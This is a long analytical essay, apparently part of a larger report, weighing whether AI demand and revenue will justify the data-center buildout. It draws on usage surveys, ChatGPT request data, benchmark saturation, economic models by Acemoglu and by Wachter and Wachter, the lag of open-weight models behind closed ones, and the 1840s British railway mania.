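In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, published the same month, the computer scientist Cal Newport gave a technical reason to expect a plateau. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were big improvements because OpenAI made the models larger and trained them on more text, in a stage called pretraining. After GPT-4, companies found that scaling up pretraining brought smaller gains, so they turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport expected post-training to bring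 steady, narrow improvements, not the leaps that AI executives were promising.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 models. The newer models had better test scores, but he doubted that this translated into value for customers. Marcus was describing what he had heard and gave no figures.

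The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) thought that GPT-5 continued the steady progress of the previous two or three years, and that people were disappointed because its name and OpenAI's statements had led them to expect a leap. His explanation differs from Newport's, since steady improvement can still make AI capable of new tasks.

### Raffel's question

A more recent version of the argument allows for continued progress. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) asks when further improvement will stop being worth its cost.

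He compares language models to airliners, which got faster and larger for many years before Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s. Boeing was then putting more of its effort into a supersonic airliner. But about 60 years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

Raffel cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training the best models grows about fivefold each year, while the computing needed to reach any given level of performance halves about every eight months. If both trends lasted two more years, training a frontier model would cost about 25 times as much as it does now, and matching today's quality would take about an eighth of the computing. Frontier models would then have to be far more valuable than good-enough ones to be worth training.

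Raffel doubts that most people would notice the difference, because a model that can settle mathematical conjectures isn't much better than its predecessor at suggesting a taco recipe. He also describes how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small display bug. The model built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the bug by changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He also says that some recent open-weight models run on modest home computers and come close to the coding ability of the best closed models of late 2025.

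The comparison with airliners supports the idea that AI's quality will level off, but not that its use will. Airlines carry more than ten times as many passengers as in 1970, although the planes are no faster. One of Newport's readers made a similar point about electricity, which hasn't changed much while people have found thousands of uses for it. If AI followed the same pattern, people would use far more of it, though probably through cheap models.

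### The argument in four steps

1. Most of what people ask AI to do is simple.
2. Simple tasks have low quality ceilings, so a better model adds nothing once the answer is good enough.
3. Small, cheap models soon reach those ceilings.
4. Customers therefore have less reason to pay extra for each new frontier model.

OpenAI's own products fit this pattern. Evans thought the most significant part of GPT-5 was its router, which picks a model for each request based on the request's complexity. A router saves money only if many requests don't need the best model. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions. The cheapest, Luna, cost a fifth as much as the most capable, Sol. Later that month OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If Sol's price stayed the same, Luna now costs about 4% as much.

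The argument is weakest where it infers revenue from the number of requests. If 99 out of 100 requests are simple questions that use 1,000 tokens each, and the other is an agent's job that uses a million tokens, the agent's job accounts for 91% of the tokens. So even if most requests are simple, most of the revenue could come from agents.

### How many people use ChatGPT

*OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. ChatGPT had 900 million in late February 2026 and was still just short of a billion at the end of July. PCWPlus, in the headline of its Hungarian report on the leaked figures, *A ChatGPT új felhasználói rekordja valójában az AI őrület lassulásának előjele*, calls the new record a sign that the AI craze is slowing.

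Part of the delay came from competition. People who switch from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini or to Claude still use AI, so a slowdown at OpenAI overstates any slowdown in the market. Even with the delay, ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, compared with eight and a half for Facebook, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

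At the end of September OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). ChatGPT gained about 20 million users a month between February and July, then about 100 million a month. Some of this sudden increase could come from a change in how users are counted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and university researchers. They used browser cookies to count visitors who hadn't logged in, so one person with a phone and a laptop could count twice. It isn't clear when OpenAI began to include such visitors in its public totals.

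The missed target and the later jump give little information about paid use. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so about one user in 18 paid for a subscription.

### Surveys of use

The best evidence for a plateau comes from young Americans. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, conducted in February and March 2026, in which 22% used AI daily and another 29% weekly. Gallup describes this as statistically similar to 2025, but the Walton Family Foundation's press release for the same survey, *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), reports an increase of four percentage points. Gallup's margin of error is 3.6 points for one survey and about 5 points for a comparison between two surveys of that size, so a four-point rise is too small to distinguish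 from no change.

The young people in Gallup's survey had also become less enthusiastic about AI, even though models improved over the year. The share who felt excited about it fell by 14 points to 22%, and the share who thought it helped them finish work faster fell by 10 points to 56%.

Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, combines Gallup's figures with several other sources in his essay *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (2026). He concludes that about a third of Americans use AI actively, a third occasionally and a third never, and that this split had changed little in the previous six to twelve months. One of his sources is Microsoft's anonymized data on working-age Americans, in which the share spending at least 90 minutes a month on the major AI services was above 30%, up three points since the end of 2025.

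Other surveys found faster growth. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) compares a February 2026 survey with one from 2024 that asked whether people had ever used a chatbot. The older wording also counts people who tried one and stopped, so the comparison may understate the growth. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* uses polls by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey of American workers aged 18 to 64. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* relies on estimated visits to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in the 40-odd countries of the Global Partnership on AI.

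| Source | Who uses AI | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Americans aged 14–29, at least weekly | 47% (2025) | 51% (early 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, chatbots | a third (2024) | about half (February 2026) |
| Edelman | US adults, at least six days a week | 8% (March 2026) | 19% (August 2026) |
| Nordqvist | Employed US adults, for work | 40.7% (November 2025) | 45.2% (May 2026) |
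| OECD | Population of member countries, chatbot websites | 18% (January 2025) | 28% (January 2026) |

These levels depend on how the pollsters ask. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily in February, including 4% who did so almost constantly. The daily share is three times what Epoch AI and Ipsos found a month later for use on at least six days a week. Comparing each survey only with its own earlier rounds is safer, and on that basis heavy use has risen most sharply.

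When customers pay by the token, revenue also depends more on heavy use than on the number of users. Researchers writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by Gallup, found that generative AI's share of all American work hours rose from 4.1% to 5.7% during 2025. Nordqvist puts the share at 6.3% in May 2026. The time people spend using AI at work therefore grew by about half in a year and a half, from a low starting point. But Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that only 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly.

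### What people ask ChatGPT for

OpenAI publishes data on ChatGPT requests. Each month it takes a million messages from adults using the consumer version, and a language model sorts them by topic. Rijo (2026) examined the data through September 2026 in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring | 26.1% | 28.1% |
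| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The number of requests of one kind can rise while their share falls, so people's increasing use of the chatbot for advice and pictures is weaker evidence than it seems that most requests are simple. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, according to TechRepublic, and has three times as many now. It probably had fewer than 400 million in July 2024, so its user base has more than tripled over the period in the table. If each user sends as many requests as before, ChatGPT now gets at least 1.8 times as many work requests as it did then, and at least as many programming requests.

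The sample also leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where much of the harder work probably went. OpenAI warns that the data likely understate business use. A programmer who used to paste code into the chatbot and now gives the whole job to Codex disappears from these figures, even if OpenAI earns much more from that programmer.

People are also still finding new tasks for chat. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from American users and linked 16.8% of the work-related ones to an occupation other than the user's own. For example, a small-business owner might review a contract without a lawyer. Some of these tasks, including contract review, have high quality ceilings because mistakes can be expensive.

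### When tests stop telling models apart

The best models now get nearly the same scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, which can look like another sign of a plateau. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the random error in that gap:

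S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

S is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when the gap is clearly real. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation (an S of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60.

That count depends on how the error is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions. If the best model gets 90% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best gets 88%, treating the test as having about 32 questions gives an S of 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. Using all 1,000 gives 0.13, which they class as low. When they recalculated with the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them kept the same label. The figure of 29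 is therefore much less reliable than the general finding that older and smaller tests separate top models less well.

Even a truly saturated test shows only that its questions have become too easy or too few. Akhtar and colleagues note that the index can also be high when all the top models do equally badly and the task is far from solved. They also cite SWE-bench Verified, a coding test in which OpenAI found automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. Scores on such a test can level off while the models keep getting better at programming. Companies also still need work done, such as replacing their billing software, after every model passes a coding test.

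### What the agents of 2026 changed

Newport's suggestion that AI might stay roughly where it was hasn't held up. Models now settle open mathematical conjectures, as Raffel acknowledges, and carry out long programming jobs. Marcus's remark hasn't held up either. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its level a year earlier, and most of it came from customers who pay by the token. Businesses wouldn't have increased their spending that fast if the new models were no more useful to them than the old ones.

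Newport's account of how models improve has held up better than his forecast. Post-training did bring its largest gains on particular kinds of work, above all programming, where a computer can check whether the result runs. But programming is expensive work, so a narrow improvement in it was worth a lot of money. OpenAI had more than 2 million weekly Codex users in early 2026. By September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, together had more than 35 million, though much of that increase may come from adding the second product.

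Altman's claim about chat is compatible with all of this, because chat is limited by how much a person can read. Someone who read a chatbot's output for eight hours a day, at 250 words a minute, would get through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, which would cost $1.60 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Delegated work doesn't have this limit, because most of the tokens an agent uses go into planning, running tools and testing the result, and nobody has to read them. People still have to check the finished work, but one person can check far more work than they could have done through a chatbot in the same time.

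### What is left of the argument

Chat alone almost certainly can't pay for the buildout. If all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $288 billion a year, less than the $402 billion customers would have to pay in 2027 if chips last five years and half of what customers pay reaches the data center. At the same price, the 50 million people who subscribed in early 2026 would pay $12 billion a year. Advertising to everyone else could add to this, but it would have to grow far beyond OpenAI's early trial, which had reached a pace of about $100 million a year.

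The point about good-enough models also holds for delegated work. The cost of agents has already pushed many businesses toward cheaper models and some toward caps on employee spending. A company selling frontier models has to keep finding harder tasks that people will pay for, because cheaper models keep taking over the easier ones.

Anyone who concludes that paid use will level off too early to pay for the buildout must also believe either that most of the valuable work people could delegate is simple, or that AI won't become reliable enough to do the rest. Raffel's evidence that most of this work is simple consists mainly of one display bug and reports that small models code well. Neither shows how much difficult work companies would delegate if they trusted the results.

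## The case that new markets will pay for the buildout

People who expect the buildout to pay off usually accept that chat can't pay for it. They estimate the size of new markets from the wages companies pay for office work, which are far larger than today's AI sales.

### Why revenue could arrive in jumps

Revenue can jump when models become reliable enough to be worth using for a task. Suppose a company pays a person $400 for a job, and checking an agent's attempt at it costs $60. If the attempt fails, the person does the job anyway. If the agent has to get 500 steps right and gets each one right 99.6% of the time, it succeeds in 13.5% of its attempts. That saves the company an average of $54 per attempt before the cost of checking, so the company wouldn't use the agent even if it were free. At 99.9% per step, the agent succeeds about 61% of the time, and the company would pay up to $183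 per attempt after covering the cost of checking. Every company with jobs like this can buy the same model, so many could start using it at about the same time.

If this is right, today's revenue is a poor guide to revenue two years from now. Cahn partly agrees. He ends his 2026 update by writing that the numbers will work only with another moment like o1, OpenAI's first model that reasoned at length before answering, or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

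One more moment of that size probably wouldn't be enough. Cahn gives Anthropic's rumored revenue as $60 billion a year. A new market that brought in that much each year for five years would earn $300 billion, a fifth of the $1.5 trillion in revenue he thinks one year's equipment needs. So the next market would have to be several times larger than Anthropic's business, or several new markets would have to open while the existing ones kept growing.

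Anthropic's sales have grown in jumps. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, puts the company's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May and more than $65 billion at the end of July. Revenue for the whole third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it can't have grown much in August and September.

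This pattern could come from a market that opened suddenly and is now filling up, or from a company losing customers to a rival. Mowshowitz prefers the second explanation, because users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's revenue over the next year would be about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continues, and about $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates measured from its prospectus. There are too few quarters of data to choose between these estimates.

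### Amodei's timetable

In February 2026 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry would be spending multiple trillions of dollars a year on computing by 2028 or 2029. He estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and tripling the amount annually, which gives about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, the 2028 capacity would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year, and the 2029 capacity $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. He found it hard to imagine that the industry wouldn't have trillions in revenue before 2030.

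A more recent interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, puts total AI capex at more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. If we double that, as Cahn does, customers would eventually have to pay more than $20 trillion.

Amodei is much surer about the technology than about the revenue. He expects AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners within about one to three years, but says trillions in revenue could take another year or two, or at most five. He gives the example of medicine, where even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, someone would still have to run the trials, get approval and manufacture the drugs. Decades after the polio vaccine was invented, health workers still haven't reached everyone with it.

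In Amodei's slow scenario, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 and reaches the trillions by 2030. But customers would have to pay about $788 billion in 2028 to cover equipment bought through 2027, even if chips last five years. Data center owners would therefore fall well short that year, even if he is right about the technology. Chips bought in 2027 would have three years of higher revenue, from 2030 to 2032, if they last five years, but only one if they last three.

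### Wages instead of software budgets

The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, was more than $30 trillion. Nolan explains that Anthropic counted all the work AI models could do, not just what companies spend on software. The figure is about a quarter of world GDP. All listed American technology companies together earned $2.4 trillion last year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*.

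SpaceX, which owns xAI, claimed a similar amount. Wachter and Wachter trace $22.7 trillion of its claimed $26.5 trillion AI market to an outside estimate of the entire digital economy. Figures like these are too high to be of much use as a ceiling on revenue.

A more informative estimate starts with wages and narrows them down to the work AI can do profitably. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 20% of American labor tasks, weighted by wages, and would be worth its cost in 23% of those. In early experiments it cut labor costs by an average of 27%. The table applies his percentages to American and world wages. American wages are calculated from GDP of $32.5 trillion and the 57% labor share in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Dwarkesh Patel puts world wages at roughly $50 trillion.

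| Per year | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| All wages | $18.5 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Wages for tasks that AI could affect | $3.7 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Wages for tasks where AI is worth its cost | $0.85 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Labor costs that AI would save | $0.23 trillion | $0.62 trillion |

The $788 billion that customers would have to pay in 2028 is more than all the labor costs that AI would save on Acemoglu's assumptions, even though it is only 8% of the world's wages for tasks that AI could affect. A sensible company wouldn't pay more for a tool than it is worth. The figures in the world column are probably too high as well, because AI saves less money where wages are low.

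But two of the percentages look out of date. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision. Companies often have to build a separate vision system for each task, while a language model can do many tasks without being rebuilt. The 27% comes from 2023 studies of people using chatbots to write or answer customers, before agents could do long jobs. If AI were worth using in half of the tasks it could affect and cut their labor cost by half, it would save $2.5 trillion a year worldwide, and sellers would need about a third of that. The case for the buildout depends much more on those two percentages than on the size of the world's wage bill.

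Sellers also may not get a large share of the savings. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Nolan that Anthropic's share could come under pressure as companies adopt specialized models built on cheaper open-source ones. If competition pushed the price of AI work down to a tenth of what workers are paid for it, doing all $10 trillion of exposed work would bring sellers only $1 trillion, unless companies bought much more of it.

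A more cautious estimate compares AI to the products of the biggest internet companies, which are each mildly useful to almost everyone and have typically earned around $100 billion a year. If AI stays that kind of product, paying for the buildout in 2028 would take about eight such businesses, or three the size of Meta, which now takes in about $258 billion a year.

This benchmark looks too low for AI that does paid work. Anthropic already earns about $67 billion a year, mostly from businesses, with far fewer users than a search engine or social network. Still, its reported goal is close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is much nearer to the internet benchmark than to $30 trillion. That goal looks low given the company's contracts, which commit it to computing payments averaging about $117 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030. To keep its current ratio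 of revenue to computing costs, it would need about $240 billion a year in revenue.

### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the hyperscalers' spending, rather than forecasting demand. They then ask how that increase in productivity would affect the economy.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output is

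Y = z^(1−α) · K^α

where K is its capital, z is its productivity, and α, set at one third, is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. AI productivity occasionally jumps, in what they call a boom, by a factor of e^ξ. A boom makes each data center more valuable but doesn't build any new ones, so companies suddenly own too little capital and rush to invest.

How much they invest depends on the assumption that the last dollar just breaks even. It earns the 15% a year that investors require, plus 25% to replace equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete, and nothing more. Under that assumption, the amount of capital that companies want rises in proportion to productivity. The size of the boom then follows from the spending:

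1. The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested an estimated $2,452 billion.
3. If productivity rises 2.69-fold, so does the capital they want, to about $1,669 billion. Adding the missing $1,049 billion and replacing worn-out equipment for four years costs $2,452 billion in total, which matches the spending.

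The spending makes sense if AI productivity has risen by a factor of about 2.7, which corresponds to a ξ of 0.99. The extra $1,049 billion of capital has to earn 40% a year, or about $420 billion, which is close to the $394 billion that data center owners need in 2028 if chips last five years. The model works backward from the companies' spending to the earnings they must expect, so it isn't independent evidence that those earnings will come.

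The model also puts a value on being ready for the next boom. A company that waits until a boom arrives won't have enough data centers to profit from it immediately, so it makes sense to build some extra capacity in advance. The term for this is

Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p · e^((1−α)ξ)

where p is the probability of a boom in the following year. With α at one third and ξ at 0.99, the last part, e^((1−α)ξ), is about 1.93. If there's no chance of a boom, Ω is 1. At the 4% yearly chance that Wachter and Wachter infer from stock prices for the years after 2030, Ω is about 1.04. At a 50% chance it's about 1.47. The capital that companies want rises with Ω to the power of 1.5, so an even chance of a boom raises it by about 78%, from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. To get there, they would have to invest $1,715 billion in 2028, before finding out whether the boom happens.

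Wachter and Wachter assume an even chance of a further boom in 2029 and again in 2030, each as large as the first:

| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Only the first row comes from the spending data. The other two depend on the assumed size of the later booms, and Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents the greatest uncertainty. In the first row, yearly investment falls to about 40% of the 2027 estimate, and companies that prepared for a boom own about $1.2 trillion more capital than they want. Spending that was sensible when companies made it ends in a glut a quarter of the time.

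Their figure of 2.7 also depends on the companies not yet building in advance for a second boom. If today's spending already reflects a 50% chance of one, the same formulas give a first boom of only about 1.9-fold, and the extra GDP in the first row drops to roughly 3%. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that building early would make the implied boom smaller, but they also leave out the neoclouds and xAI, and including them would make it larger.

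### Why Acemoglu's forecast is so much lower

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the 20% of tasks that AI could affect by the 23% of those where it's worth its cost, and by an overall cost saving of 14.4%. He gets the 14.4% by adjusting a 27% saving on labor, since wages are only part of costs. He lowers the productivity estimate to 0.53% because early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects smaller savings where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

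Comparing 0.7% with 5% to 58% exaggerates the disagreement, because Acemoglu's 0.7% measures productivity and the others measure GDP, which also grows when companies invest more. His GDP estimates run from 0.90% to 1.56%. Wachter and Wachter's lowest estimate is about three and a half times his highest, and they expect the growth sooner.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the two sides' different assumptions. Acemoglu uses measured savings from early AI tools and assumes that AI won't transform science within ten years. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies' spending is worthwhile. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog, objects that Acemoglu's paper would be misleading if large gains from science came in years 10 to 15. That's a fair criticism of a forecast about AI's importance, but it matters less here because gains after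 2034 would come too late to pay for chips bought in 2026.

The two sides also treat bottlenecks differently. In the Wachters' model, extra AI output adds to the rest of the economy's output. In practice, an AI system might design a building in an hour while the permits and concrete take as long as before. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by the economist Jones on such "weak links", which can hold back growth even after AI has automated many tasks. The Wachters accept that growth could stall this way, and give this as one reason further booms may not come.

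Newer data would raise Acemoglu's number, but it is unclear by how much. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reports experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI models of different sizes, and projects the trend forward. The paper replaces his 27% with a productivity gain of 175%, leaves out the 23% step, and gets a total of about 20% over ten years.

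That total is too high even on the paper's own assumptions. Someone who becomes 175% more productive finishes the same work in 36% of the time, which cuts the labor cost by 64%, not 175%. Using 64% lowers the total to about 7%, and restoring the 23% factor lowers it to 1.7%. Acemoglu could treat productivity gains and cost savings as equal because his were small, but they differ widely when the gains are this large.

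MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that he has also asked which applications will really change how people work. Coding has since become one such application, but there would have to be several more for his forecast to be badly wrong.

### Spending out of fear

The main objection to predicting the future from investment is that spending reflects what companies believe, and they may be wrong. They may also be spending because they're afraid of falling behind. In 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the "risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in September 2025 that AI could be a bubble, but kept spending. Dubach (2026), in *AI Capex Arms Race*, argues that a company that slows down is betting that the change AI brings will be smaller than its rivals think, and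 that few boards will take that bet. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes a similar point in its prospectus, warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop AI that can improve itself.

Companies can overspend this way without making a mistake. Suppose two companies each earn $100 billion a year, and new data centers would cost each of them $60 billion. If only one builds, it takes $80 billion of business from the other.

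| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | $40 billion | $120 billion |
| Company doesn't build | $20 billion | $100 billion |

Each company is better off building whatever its rival does, so both build and both end up with $40 billion instead of $100 billion. Total revenue doesn't grow, so an economist who saw only the spending would wrongly infer a productivity boom.

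Wachter and Wachter discuss this kind of race and reply that the implied boom stays large when they calculate it for each company separately, from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Each company must therefore be expecting a large gain, but these gains may not all be possible at once. The calculation assumes that the whole gain comes from higher productivity, but some of it could be business that each company hopes to win from the others or avoid losing to them.

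Their other, better reply is that managers can also invest too little, because they dislike risk, stick to old habits or want to protect a monopoly. Amodei, for example, told Patel that if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. So he buys less than his own forecasts would justify, and Patel pressed him on this. Anthropic's commitments have grown since then, but the payments due by 2030 are still a small fraction of $1 trillion a year.

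Amodei also said he had the impression that some competitors hadn't "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But the threat of bankruptcy that restrains Anthropic is much weaker for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, whose older businesses could absorb a very expensive mistake. Those four companies account for most of the spending from which Wachter and Wachter infer a boom.

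## The case that AI stays useful but its builders lose money

AI could take over as much work as Amodei expects, and the companies that built the data centers could still lose money. People who hold the third position expect competition between sellers to leave customers with nearly all of the gain. Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that a technology can transform the economy even if investors put too much money into it early on.

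### How competition hands the gains to customers

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 illustrate how this could happen. Out of every $100 that customers paid, about $15 went on serving them and another $40 on other computing, mostly for developing new models. Suppose a rival with an equally good model offers the same work for $30. If Anthropic matches that price, it has $15 left after serving the customer. That doesn't cover the $40, but Anthropic has already spent that money, and it gets nothing if it doesn't match the offer. The rival is in the same position, so both have a reason to keep cutting until the price is close to $15. The customer then gets the work for a fraction of the old price, and neither lab recovers what it spent on development.

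Prices can fall that far only if rivals' models are about equally good, customers are willing to switch, and sellers have spare computing capacity for the customers they win. Open-weight models make such a drop more likely, because any company with chips can run one without paying to train it.

The companies behind an AI product wouldn't all lose equally. A customer who leaves Claude for an open-weight model on Amazon's servers still pays Amazon, which has released its own open-weight model, Ergo. The main danger for data center owners is that too many of them will rent out the same chips. Rents could then fall toward the cost of power and upkeep, as the labs' prices fall toward $15. Wang and Chen therefore judge each layer separately. They think the big AI infrastructure suppliers have real profits, but that the labs' valuations may rest on aggressive assumptions about margins.

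### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, gives the latest estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. He measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model scored 368.

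The gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, but the gap grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out. An average is therefore more informative. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of about four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

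*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that the time open models take to match the first leading closed model of a generation halves with each generation of AI. That time fell from 8.5 months for models that reason before answering to between 4.8 and 6 months for agents, depending on the closed model used, a drop of somewhat less than half. Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo in 2026.

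Test scores probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Cloutier and colleagues give this as one reason they still use Anthropic's Fable for their own work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

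With a four-month gap, customers can buy a cheap model that matches the best one from four months earlier. That is enough for any task the earlier model already did as well as it can be done.

### How easily customers switch

Many of Anthropic's business customers can cut back or leave with little notice. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's growth slowed because users preferred GPT-6 Astra, customers switched within a few months of its release.

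The evidence that customers are moving to open models is weaker. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. But the figures are from different months and count tokens, which are much cheaper on open models. Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on data and AI, says in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* (2026) that many AI teams are exploring a move to open models. He admits to a bias toward open source, and teams that explore a move may not make it. None of this evidence shows how many customers have left a closed model for good.

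Switching models is also harder for some customers than others. A company whose software sends a model one kind of request can test a cheaper model in an afternoon. A team that uses Claude Code every day would have to change its tools and habits as well, which is partly why labs sell products around their models.

### British railways in the 1840s

Railways are the best-documented example of a useful technology that lost its investors money. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites estimates that railway construction reached 6.7% of British GDP in 1847. The hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending is about 2.6% of American GDP. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) estimates that the 1840s boom absorbed about £160 million, twice as much as the 1830s boom.

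People used the new lines. Railways carried 24.5 million passengers in 1842 and 66.8 million in 1850, but their income from passengers only about doubled, from £3.1 million to £6.5 million. Campbell and Turner compare the companies that already existed in 1843 with the same group, after mergers, in 1850:

| Average for established companies | 1843 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles of track | 36 | 153 |
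| People in the districts served, per mile of track | 11,761 | 7,013 |
| Routes where no other company offered an alternative | 85% | 66% |
| Third-class fare per mile | 1.2 pence | 0.9 pence |
| Yearly profit per mile of track | £1,811 | £1,231 |
| Return on capital | 4.7% | 3.3% |

Competition explains only part of this decline. The new lines also ran through less populated areas because the companies were running out of good routes, much as AI companies would run out of valuable tasks under the first position. In *The Railway Mania* (2012), Odlyzko writes that promoters promised construction costs of about £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile. Construction cost 50% to 100% more than promised, and the new lines seem to have earned mostly £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year.

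Railway shares fell 66% from their 1845 peak by April 1850. According to Odlyzko, the industry's return on all its capital fell from 5.48% in 1845 to 3.31% in 1850. It had recovered only to 4.83% by 1872, partly because a third boom in the 1860s added about as much track as the second. Few of the companies went bankrupt, because Parliament limited how much they could borrow. The original companies and their successors still owned the lines, and their shareholders took most of the loss.

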